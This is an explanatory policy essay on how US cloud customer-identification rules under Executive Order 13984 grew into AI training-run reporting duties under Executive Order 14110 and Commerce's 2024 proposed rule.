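# From Executive Order 13984 to Executive Order 14110: how cloud customer screening became AI policy

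## The 2021 order: identifying foreign customers to stop hackers

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It instructed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the same emergency powers to find out which foreign customers train large AI models on rented American computers, which made a measure against hacking part of AI policy.

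Trump set out the problem in the order's opening paragraph. Foreign hackers rent American servers and use them for attacks. Investigators who want to know who rented a server have to go through legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, and by the time they finish, the hackers have often moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence on the old ones. The law firm Freshfields, writing a day after the signing, compared this to whack-a-mole. A hacker can quickly set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others), attack from it, erase it and start again elsewhere.

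Foreign resellers make hackers harder to pursue. These are people or companies abroad that open accounts with American cloud providers to resell the service. Their buyers may resell it again, and the American provider may know only the first reseller.

Hackers also have reasons to prefer American servers, as The Record reported in *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. An American server has a domestic IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), so its traffic does not stand out. And the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, may not monitor American networks.

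### Cloud infrastructure and customer checks

The order covers Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), which is rented computing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are familiar examples. The definition includes virtual servers and "bare-metal" servers, where a single customer gets a whole physical machine. It applies whether the provider helps configure the service or only keeps it available.

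Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*, thought the order's wording could cover cloud email, messaging and perhaps some social media. That reading seems too broad, since the customer must be able to run software "that is not predefined", which webmail users cannot do. But the order's exact scope was unclear, and Trump left it to the Commerce Department to define.

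The duty to identify customers comes from banking. Banks have to establish who a customer is before or while they serve them, a requirement usually called know-your-customer, or KYC. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 told Nextgov, in *The Hack Roundup* (2021), that financial firms already collected much the same information, "so there is precedent for rules like these." He still expected arguments about cost and privacy.

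### The emergency powers behind the order

Trump relied on an existing law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter allows this only when an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026).

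The 2021 order relied on a national emergency that President Barack Obama had declared on 1 April 2015 in *Executive Order 13694* (2015), citing the growing number and severity of cyberattacks from abroad. He let the Treasury freeze the American property of people who attack critical infrastructure, disrupt computer networks or steal trade secrets and funds, and prohibited Americans from supplying them with goods or services.

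So even before 2021 a cloud company could not lawfully rent a server to a hacker on the Treasury's list. But the ban works only if the Treasury knows who the hacker is, so it can list them, and the company knows who its customer is, so it can refuse them. The 2021 order was meant to provide this missing information.

The signed order requires checks only on foreign customers, which also fits IEEPA's concern with foreign threats better than an earlier draft did. That draft, which Axios described in *Scoop* (2020), would have had providers collect data on both American and foreign customers. The narrower rule creates a practical difficulty, because a provider has to work out which customers are foreign before it knows whose identity it must verify.

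In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The ruling probably does little harm to the 2021 order. The majority reasoned that the act's other powers have nothing to do with raising revenue and fit actions such as "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fairly describes a record-keeping duty for cloud companies with foreign customers. Still, the case was about tariffs, and opponents of cloud rules could use an argument made by three of the six justices in the majority, that a president needs clear permission from Congress before finding sweeping new powers in an old statute.

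### What Trump told Commerce to do

Section 1 of the order deals with identity. It gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations under which providers must verify any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to keep records of:

- the customer's name, national identification number and address;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet address;
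- an email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The verification documents and procedures were to cover sub-lessees as well as lessees, so Commerce could extend the checks to resellers' customers. Providers would keep the records and have to limit third-party access to them. Section 1 does not require providers to send the records to the government. Investigators would still need legal process to obtain them, but providers would have them on file.

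Commerce could also grant exemptions, after consulting the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. It could base an exemption on a finding that a provider, a type of account or a type of customer "complies with security best practices" that deter abuse. A company that was good at catching hackers by other means might therefore avoid the identity checks.

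Section 2, the harsher part, lets Commerce impose "special measures" that ban foreign customers' accounts or attach conditions to them. Commerce can target a whole country or territory if it has reasonable grounds to find that a "significant number" of foreign persons there either offer American cloud services that hackers use or obtain such services directly for hacking. It can target a single foreign person if it finds a pattern of the same conduct.

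Trump's order required Commerce to weigh several factors before imposing a special measure. For a country, these included how much hacking came from it and whether it had a treaty with the United States for sharing evidence. For a person, they included how far the person's services had legitimate uses and whether a milder measure would be enough. Commerce also had to consider the burden on American providers and legitimate businesses. No special measure could take effect until 180 days after Commerce issued the final identity rule.

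Lawyers at Steptoe saw a model for this in section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers foreign banks and jurisdictions "of primary money laundering concern". The wording is similar, and in both cases the government restricts foreigners by telling American companies whom they may serve.

Section 3 is about cooperation and would not bind any company. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security had 120 days to consult the industry on sharing information about threats, and 240 days to send the president a report on voluntary sharing among providers, reporting incidents to the government, and legal protection for companies that share information.

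Three definitions matter for everything that came later:

- A *US IaaS product* is any IaaS product that a US person owns or that anyone operates on US territory.
- A *US IaaS provider* is any US person that offers an IaaS product.
- A *foreign person* is any individual or entity that is not a US person. US persons are citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States.

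Location and place of incorporation thus matter as much as nationality. A Russian citizen who lives in Boston is a US person, so section 1 would not require any provider to verify them. A bakery in Lyon that hosts its website with Amazon is a foreign person. A cloud service that an American company runs from its data center in Frankfurt is covered, because a US person owns the product.

The order does not mention artificial intelligence or set a threshold of computing power. Its definition of IaaS includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", so it covers a free trial account as well as a cluster of thousands of processors. This makes sense for Trump's purpose, because a hacker needs very little computing power and a free account that nobody checks is close to ideal.

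### What the records would show

In a hypothetical case, someone abroad rents a small virtual server in Virginia for ten dollars, uses it for nine days to control malware inside an Ohio hospital's network, and then deletes it. The hospital finds the server's IP address in its logs, and the FBI traces the address to the provider.

If the provider kept the kinds of records listed in section 1, it could answer a subpoena with a name, an identification number, payment records and a list of logins. The FBI could then trace the payment card to a bank, or the cryptocurrency wallet to an exchange, and compare the login times with the hospital's logs. The records are valuable mainly because they would survive the deletion of the server.

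The records required by Section 1 cover who the customer is and when they connect. They would not show what software ran on the server or which files passed through it, so the FBI could not use them to recover what a hacker had erased from the disk.

The name may also be useless. SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* reported that Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity chief, doubted the order would work. The article also noted that hackers often break into existing cloud accounts instead of opening new ones, and that they can open new ones with stolen identities. If our hacker had used a stolen identity, the FBI would find the victim. If the hacker had hijacked a dental practice's account, the FBI would find the dentist, though the login records might also show an unfamiliar IP address. If the hacker had rented the server through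 a reseller, the provider's file might describe only the reseller, depending on how far down the chain Commerce's rule reached.

### O'Brien's justification and the SolarWinds hack

National Security Advisor Robert O'Brien defended the order in a White House statement the day it was issued, saying it would close a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". He claimed that abuse of American IaaS had figured in "every cyber incident during the last four years", and named the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and at SolarWinds. He offered no other support for so sweeping a claim.

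SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software many large organizations use. Hackers had put malicious code into its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers received them. American officials blamed Russia, which denied it. Claims Journal (2021) reported that by February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that were compromised.

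The hack was in the news, and reporters linked the order to it. Reuters, in *Trump seeks to curb foreign cyber meddling on last day in office* (Malay Mail, 2021), wrote that the order followed the hacking campaign. Bloomberg, in *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (Insurance Journal, 2021), wrote that the order "is viewed as a response" to the hack.

The dates suggest that the order did not originate as a response to the SolarWinds hack. *White House drafts order that could restrict Amazon, Microsoft global cloud computing* (Overly and Geller, 2020) described the draft on 4 December 2020. FireEye first published its findings on SolarWinds on 13 December, according to *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020). Nextgov had heard that the order had been in preparation for over two years. The hack may also have had little effect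 on when Trump signed the order, since officials were already hoping in early December to have the text on his desk by the end of the year. Neither the order nor the letter to Congress that the White House (2021) released with it mentions SolarWinds.

O'Brien had a better case that the order fitted the hack. FireEye's analysts, in an account now on Google Cloud's website, found that the attackers mostly used IP addresses from the victim's own country through virtual private servers, a type of product the order covers. *Latest on the SVR's SolarWinds Hack* (Schneier, 2021) collects press findings that the hackers worked from servers inside the United States, where the NSA could not watch them. Neuberger confirmed that they had launched the attack from inside the country.

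But in other steps of the campaign, the hackers forged login tokens and took over privileged accounts in their victims' own Microsoft cloud systems, and checking new customers would not have prevented that. Elizabeth Wharton of the security firm Scythe told Nextgov that the order was "more likely to address Hollywood piracy than a SolarWinds-style attack". She was referring to illegal streaming sites, which also run on rented servers.

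Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made what seems to be the best argument for the order. He suggested that identity checks could push hackers to servers outside the United States, where the government could track them more easily, as Route Fifty reported in *Trump's last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021). The checks could do this even if hackers gave false names, as long as they were a nuisance. It is hard to say how much they would hinder a state intelligence service with a stock of stolen identities. Alperovitch also warned that the cost could weigh heavily on smaller providers and lose them foreign business.

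### An order without a rule

Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a customer verification rule. That deadline fell on 18 July 2021, nearly six months into Biden's presidency. Cloud providers did not have to verify anyone until Commerce issued a rule.

It was unclear whether Biden would keep the order. Alex Stamos, a Stanford professor who was helping SolarWinds recover, told Bloomberg that Biden "might just wholesale wipe out every executive order too". Grant Schneider, a former federal chief information security officer, expected the order to force the new administration to take up the problem. Biden let the order stand. In March 2021 he renewed the 2015 cyber emergency for another year (White House, 2021), which preserved the order's legal basis while Commerce decided what to do with it.

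## 2021 to 2023: industry resists, and AI enters the argument

Commerce missed the July 2021 deadline for proposing a rule. It instead published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule. According to Coyle (2021), who blogs about security regulation, Commerce sent the notice to White House reviewers on 6 August, nearly three weeks after the deadline, and they cleared it on 13 September. It came out on 24 September, with a month for replies.

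The U.S. Department of Commerce's notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), has fifteen numbered questions, none of which mentions AI. Several concern weak points in Trump's order. Commerce asked whether providers could check foreign customers without checking everyone, and whether they knew who was using the accounts they sold to resellers. It also asked how European and Californian privacy law would affect the records. In question 14, it acknowledged that foreign hackers can often supply fake names and government documents, and asked whether checks during the life of an account might matter more than checks at the start.

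Commerce received 21 comments and summarized them in its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It said commenters "generally supported" making providers verify all prospective customers, though some expected hackers to get around any such rule. That description is surprisingly favorable, since at least two prominent filers wanted the government to scrap the order. The summary omits those requests, which Commerce had no power to grant because only a president could rescind the order. Commerce gave no tally, and it may have been describing a majority made up largely of organizations that would not have to do the verifying.

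### The case against identity checks

One of those requests was *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, accepted the order's goal and saw "some merit" in providers knowing more about their business customers, but he did not think the checks would work.

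His first difficulty was telling who is foreign. A provider would have to make Americans prove that they are American, because otherwise a foreign hacker could claim to be one. Electronic identity systems were not widely available, so staff would have to examine passports and business registrations by hand, remotely and in many languages. Customers would have to send scans, which hackers might then try to steal. And the people the government most wanted to find would cheat. They could use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that somebody else had already verified.

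The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, also supported the goal but asked for the order's repeal. It had first raised its concerns with the White House budget office on 27 January 2021, eight days after Trump signed the order. Much of its filing is about Europe, where several governments were backing programs that the Chamber thought likely to shut out American cloud companies. The United States and the European Union were also negotiating a replacement for Privacy Shield, an agreement on transferring personal data that the EU's top court had struck down in 2020, partly over American surveillance. An American rule that made cloud companies store Europeans' national identification numbers would have come at an awkward time.

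The cloud companies made a similar argument. Friedman (2021) reported in *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse*, written for the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity, that Microsoft and Google Cloud wanted Commerce to retreat from the proposal because their existing defenses met the government's aims. Microsoft cited "the sophistication of malicious threat actors" as a reason not to rely on providers to verify national identity. BSA, a software industry association, doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs. It argued that anyone skilled enough to launch attacks from American servers, often with a foreign government's help, could also evade the data collection.

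The cost complaint had some substance. Commenters told Commerce that providers collected no standard set of data when they opened an account, but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Trump's list called for much more information than that.

### Watching behavior instead of checking papers

Industry proposed a "risk-based approach" instead, a term that could mean two things. Under the milder version, which Commerce had suggested in its notice, every provider would have to meet a few identity requirements but could design the rest of its program around its own risks. Some commenters liked this because providers could adjust their checks as hackers changed their methods.

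The stronger version would replace most identity checks with monitoring. The Chamber said providers already watch for unusual activity, detect abuse and close the accounts responsible. Monitoring can detect a server that is scanning thousands of hospital networks even if the customer signed up with a stolen passport. Many commenters hoped Commerce would publish a list of security practices that would qualify companies for the exemption in Trump's order.

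Monitoring may stop an attack sooner, but it leaves later investigators with only what the customer chose to enter in the sign-up form. Voluntary information sharing between companies and government, which ITIF prefers, has the same gap unless the companies have useful information to share.

### Hollywood and the other supporters

Elizabeth Wharton's remark that the order would do more about Hollywood piracy than about another SolarWinds proved apt. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates* reported that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, was among the order's most enthusiastic supporters. The association wanted providers to verify American customers as well as foreign ones, keep the information accurate, and close the accounts of customers who gave false information and would not correct it. It also wanted fines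 for providers that failed to comply, and it wanted to extend the duty to verify customers to domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

The studios agreed with the cloud companies about the facts. In the studios' experience, the operators of pirate sites "almost always misrepresent their identity", so they concluded that the checks had to be stricter.

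According to Commerce's summary, many commenters wanted law enforcement to have better access to the data held by domain registries and registrars, the businesses that administer and sell web addresses. The Coalition for a Secure & Transparent Internet (2023), which campaigns on the issue, explains that anyone could once look up who had registered a domain through a directory called WHOIS. Much of that information disappeared from public view in 2018, when the body that oversees domain names applied the EU's new privacy law. A federal rule about online identity gave people who had lost this access a chance to seek it again. But their request fit the order poorly, because the order covers services on which customers can run their own software, and registrars sell only names.

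The International Center for Law and Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* argued more generally that a cloud company may verify fewer customers than would be best for society, because it profits from anonymous accounts while the victims of hacking bear much of the harm. The center favored a small set of checks at sign-up, repeated later, and wanted to let providers choose the technology. TorrentFreak's *Research Center* pointed out that the film association had given the center $200,000, according to a 2018 tax filing. The funding is a reason to read the comments with care, but it does not determine whether the argument about incentives is correct.

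### Does evasion defeat the purpose?

The center's filing also contains the best reply to the evasion argument. The center wanted enough information for courts and police "in most, but not all, cases". On this view, a rule that fails against Russian intelligence can still be worthwhile if it helps catch an ordinary extortion gang.

Commerce wanted to deter hackers and to help investigate them. Evasion weakens deterrence more than investigation. A hacker who can give a false name is not deterred, but making the name convincing requires a document, a payment method and a connection that are consistent with each other, and each may leave a trace. Proponents of the evasion argument also overstated it, because they based it mostly on the most capable attackers, though these are the attackers the government worries about most.

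Castro's point about nationality seems harder to answer. Checking every customer, as the film association wanted, would close that gap, but it would extend to millions of Americans a duty that Trump had confined to foreigners. Neither side had much evidence. ITIF sensibly suggested that government and industry study whether the proposed rules would work before Commerce wrote any.

### Two years without a rule

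Commerce published no proposal for more than two years after the comment period closed in October 2021, and its summary of the comments does not explain the delay. Meanwhile, in March 2023, the Biden administration issued a National Cybersecurity Strategy. According to NYU's *National Cybersecurity Strategy 2023*, the strategy expected cloud providers to make reasonable attempts to stop abuse and to follow a risk-based approach guided by the 2021 order. The administration had thus adopted the industry's phrase, "risk-based approach," while keeping an order that much of the industry wanted withdrawn.

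The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) assigned this work to Commerce in July. Initiative 2.4.1, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, required Commerce to propose a rule for providers and resellers, including standards for deciding which "risk-based prevention approach" would qualify for an exemption. The deadline was the end of September 2023, according to Workforce Bulletin's *White House Releases National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, but Commerce missed that deadline too.

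Negotiations with Europe may explain part of the wait. Both ITIF and the Chamber had warned against disrupting them, and the European Commission approved the new data agreement in July 2023, the same month the White House gave Commerce its new deadline. This explanation is an inference from the dates, and there is better evidence that the government had not decided what the rule was for.

In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of company executives that advises the president, to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure and what companies were doing about it voluntarily. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) records that officials could not specify which kinds of abuse concerned them most. Some officials thought identity checks would make the cloud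 market more transparent and threats easier to monitor. At least one official, who had no data on whether the requirement would be useful, thought fixed lists of identity data were poorly suited to the problem.

NSTAC concluded that the checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. It repeated many of the objections from 2021 and added others. Rules aimed at foreigners would give hackers a stronger reason to pose as Americans. Demand for convincing identities would enlarge the market for stolen ones. People living under authoritarian governments might stop using American services for fear that their security police would find out. Customers in countries with little concern about Chinese data collection might switch to Alibaba or Huawei.

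The committee also qualified Dmitri Alperovitch's argument that pushing hackers onto foreign servers would make them easier to track. Intelligence services that collect abroad could benefit, but investigators who rely on American warrants and subpoenas would lose access to the evidence.

NSTAC was hardly a disinterested judge, since Microsoft and Amazon, which would have had to carry out the checks, both had executives leading its work. NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), the minutes of its vote on 26 September 2023, shows that Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the committee and that Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the study. The members approved the report unanimously. Tan presented the conclusion in softer terms, saying that identity checks "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse, which leaves open that they might help alongside other measures. The committee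 admitted that it had seen no rigorous study of the options, so its own conclusion lacked that evidence too.

NSTAC's findings mention AI once, as a tool that might help detect and prevent abuse. Five weeks after the vote, Biden made the training of AI models a reason for cloud companies to report on their customers.

### Two reasons to watch AI computing

The idea of applying cloud customer screening to AI had developed separately from the argument about hackers, for two reasons. The first was to let governments see who was building potentially dangerous models. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent them. A cloud company can therefore notice a large training run before the model exists.

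*Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Microsoft published in May 2023, proposed licenses for the data centers that handle the most capable models and a scheme modeled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Developers would know which cloud their model ran on, and whichever company dealt directly with a customer would know who that customer was. Less than two years earlier, Microsoft had opposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The positions are compatible, since the 2021 order applied to every foreigner with a trial account and the new proposal concerned a small number of very powerful systems, but one of the largest cloud companies had now endorsed the principle of identifying customers.

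In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the government to set a threshold of computing power, high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjustable as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report the high-risk ones. This avoids much of the cost objection from 2021, because few customers would reach the threshold. It also makes evasion harder. A hacker needs only one cheap server for a few days, while a developer training a frontier model spends far more and uses enough hardware to be noticed, though it could try to split the work among several accounts or providers.

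The second reason was to deny computing power to China. In October 2022 Commerce barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. But export controls apply when someone ships a chip, and Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not in itself an export, so a company in Shanghai that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in another country. ITIF had told Commerce in 2021 that special measures were probably unnecessary because export controls already let the government restrict cloud services, but the chip rules showed that this power was incomplete.

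In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies under American sanctions were getting access to restricted chips through cloud providers and rental arrangements. Some of the providers were Chinese, so an identity rule for American companies would not have covered them. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the Biden administration was preparing to restrict Chinese customers' use of American cloud services. When Commerce tightened the chip controls on 17 October, it asked for public comments on how to address remote access.

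Oversight and denial call for different rules. Oversight requires a report on any large training run, whoever the customer is, but lets the customer continue, while denial requires the provider to find out whether a customer is Chinese and, if so, refuse service. Both begin with identifying the customer, so Egan and Heim could present their scheme as serving both. The 2021 order alone could not easily achieve denial because its special measures depended on findings about hacking.

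Commerce had already been told to write a customer identity rule when Biden signed the 2023 order, and the July 2023 assignment concerned only the 2021 order. In January 2024, Commerce wrote that it was adding AI because foreign hackers could rent large-scale computing to train models that "can assist or automate their malicious cyber activity". That reason is closer to the oversight aim than to denial, and it ties AI to the hacking emergency on which the 2021 order is based.

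The influence of the outside proposals on the 2023 order can only be inferred. The order cites neither Microsoft nor Egan and Heim, as one would expect of an executive order. Microsoft's paper came out five months before the order, early enough to have influenced it. Egan and Heim's appeared in the month of the signing, probably too late to shape the text unless officials had heard the ideas beforehand. Commerce officials certainly had the case for denying chips to China in mind that October, since they had just asked the public about it, but that does not establish that Biden wanted the reports for that reason.

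## The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule: reporting AI training runs

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of it covers subjects such as civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The rules for cloud companies take up about two of its 36 pages in the Federal Register. They are in section 4.2, which creates separate reporting duties for companies that develop AI and companies that rent out computers.

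### Two duties under two laws

In subsection 4.2(a), Biden told Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. Commerce was to do this under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents steer industry for national defense. The companies would have to tell the government about their training plans, their safety tests, who holds the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how those weights are protected. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large, general-purpose model that is good at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily become good at them. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report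 where the clusters are and how powerful they are.

Subsections 4.2(c) and (d) concern cloud companies. The first gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring American providers to report any foreign person who uses their service to train a reportable model, meaning a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Foreign resellers would have to make the same report to their American provider, which would pass it on to Commerce.

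Subsection 4.2(d) gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule requiring foreign resellers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. It has little to do with AI, since it covers even customers who only want to host a website. Its list of records comes from the 2021 order, without the national identification number.

The split between developers and cloud companies is practical because Commerce can demand information from a developer in California but has little power over one in Shanghai. If the Shanghai developer rents American computers, Commerce can ask the cloud company that provides them. The biggest difference between the 2023 order and the 2021 order is that reports on AI training would go to the government automatically. Under the 2021 order, providers would keep customer records until an investigator subpoenaed them.

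### Why Biden described the threat as hacking

IEEPA (text on govinfo) lets a president use emergency powers only against the threat in a declared emergency and not "for any other purpose", so a new threat requires a new declaration. Biden relied on the 2015 emergency, which concerned cyberattacks from abroad, and this made it difficult to describe the danger of foreign training runs in broader terms. Rather than declare a new emergency about AI, he treated foreign AI training as part of the hacking problem.

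In his message to Congress, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden wrote that he was responding to the continuing cyber emergency and to "developments in associated technologies". He listed only the cloud provisions as emergency measures, so the rest of the order did not depend on IEEPA.

The choice probably narrowed the policy. The order sets developers' reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), but lowers it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. The cloud provisions have no lower threshold for biological models. A foreign laboratory could rent American chips and train a biological model with 10²⁴ operations, and its provider would not have to report it. Biden did not explain the difference, but a biology threshold would have been hard to defend as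 a measure against hackers.

### The interim test for a reportable model

The order let Commerce decide which models were reportable. Until it did, a model would count if it met both of these conditions:

- its training requires more than 10²⁶ operations;
- the training takes place on a cluster in a single data center, with links between machines of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

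Neither condition concerns hacking, so a very large weather forecasting model would meet the test, but a small model trained only to write malware would not.

At full capacity, the smallest qualifying cluster would reach the first threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. Clusters run below full capacity because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, which is plausible for a large training run, it would take about 29 days.

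Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so the smallest qualifying cluster would have about 100,000 of them. At 40% utilization, the run would use some 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. A criminal gang is unlikely to spend that much on a model, though a government might. The largest known data center has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. It could finish the same run in about four days at the same utilization.

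The hacker in the earlier example rents a ten-dollar server in Virginia to attack an Ohio hospital. Even at a trillion operations per second, that server would need about three million years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The provider would have to check the hacker's identity under the 2021 order but would have no AI training to report.

Suppose a foreign developer rents 60,000 H100s in Virginia and another 60,000 in Oregon, and trains one model on both. The model may well need more than 10²⁶ operations, but the run falls outside the literal test because the machines are not in a single data center and neither site reaches 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of 90,000 H100s in one building would also fall short of the capacity threshold, and it would take only about three days longer to train the model than the smallest cluster that qualifies. For developers who report under 4.2(a), the number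 of training operations is enough by itself. Commerce could have removed the cluster condition for cloud customers too, since the order allowed it to replace the test.

The test also doesn't count the computing used to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another, if the second model makes many attempts or reasons for longer when someone uses it. This seems a serious gap in a measure against hackers, who can download a model someone else trained and run it on rented servers for far less than training one would cost.

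### How many models have passed the threshold

No known model had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about a fifth of that. The first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

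The institute estimates that two more models exceed it. They are xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run in its 2026 summary at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which the estimate is speculative. The true number of models above it is probably higher, because companies often keep these figures secret and the institute's detailed list stops in mid-2025. In May 2025 the institute projected about ten such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027.

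Larger training runs have not been the only way to improve models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies also spent heavily on more efficient methods, and describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4 but about as good.

All three models above the threshold come from American companies, so no cloud provider would have had to report them as foreign training runs. The largest foreign model with an estimate on the detailed list is China's GLM-4-Plus, at about a third of the threshold. On the public evidence, the interim test would have produced no reports up to mid-2025. Newer foreign models may have exceeded the threshold since.

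### One regulation for both orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. It had filed the text on 26 January, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline. The identity rule under the 2021 order was by then two and a half years late, and Commerce combined it with the AI reporting requirement in one proposed regulation. The AI deadline may have finally prompted Commerce to propose the identity rule, though the White House had already been pressing for it in 2023.

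Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. The provider would first determine whether a prospective customer is a US person, using "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claims to be one. This check addresses Daniel Castro's objection that a foreign hacker could pretend to be American, but, as he warned, it would require Americans to provide information too.

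If the customer and its owners were all American, the rest of the program would not apply. Otherwise, the provider would collect most of the details listed in the 2021 order and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents or other methods, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it, which would make it harder to hide behind a shell company. The provider would keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and would certify its program to Commerce every year.

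Commerce gave the industry some of what it had asked for in 2021. Providers could adapt their checks to their size and risks and would not have to collect national identification numbers, a requirement Commerce now considered unduly burdensome. Commerce also left out domain name registration, which disappointed people who had wanted better access to registrars' data.

Foreign resellers would need programs of their own. Lawyers at DWT noted that the government would have no direct way to enforce this requirement, so the American provider would need to do so. If a reseller did not fix its problems, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

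As several commenters had requested, the proposed rule would not count foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers, but it would count foreign branches. Whether a customer in Frankfurt had its identity checked or its AI training reported might therefore depend on whether the American company had incorporated its German business separately. A subsidiary might still count as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's service, but Commerce did not discuss this.

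### What a provider would report about AI training

The proposed rule set no computing threshold. Commerce defined a reportable model as one that could help with malicious cyber activity and has either the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or other "technical parameters of concern". It planned to set thresholds later in interpretive rules, which agencies can normally issue without asking for public comment. Companies therefore had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover.

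The definition also covers more than hacking. Commerce's list of worrying uses includes generating disinformation, as well as finding software vulnerabilities and controlling hacked machines remotely. Elsewhere in the proposal, Commerce defined malicious cyber activity as trying to compromise computer systems, networks or the information on them. Using AI to write false news stories does not necessarily involve any of that.

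A provider would have 15 days to report after a covered transaction took place or it learned of one. It would count as knowing about a transaction if it had reason to believe one had taken place or deliberately avoided the facts. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its provider, which would have to send the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

The report would identify the customer in much the same detail as the identity program would. It would also give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the main type of chip, the measures for protecting the model's weights, and any security incidents in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code. Commerce could then ask for more information about any risk to national security, even one that didn't involve hacking.

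Commerce gave four examples of transactions that a company would have to report:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a reportable model on an American provider's computers.
- An American company invests in a foreign company, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.
- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client. After training starts, it learns that the model will meet the conditions after all.
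- An American company trains a reportable model for a foreign client on computers housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training makes the report, and the owner of the building does not.

The second example matters because cloud companies often invest in AI startups this way. The last two would extend the duty beyond renting out servers to training a model for a client.

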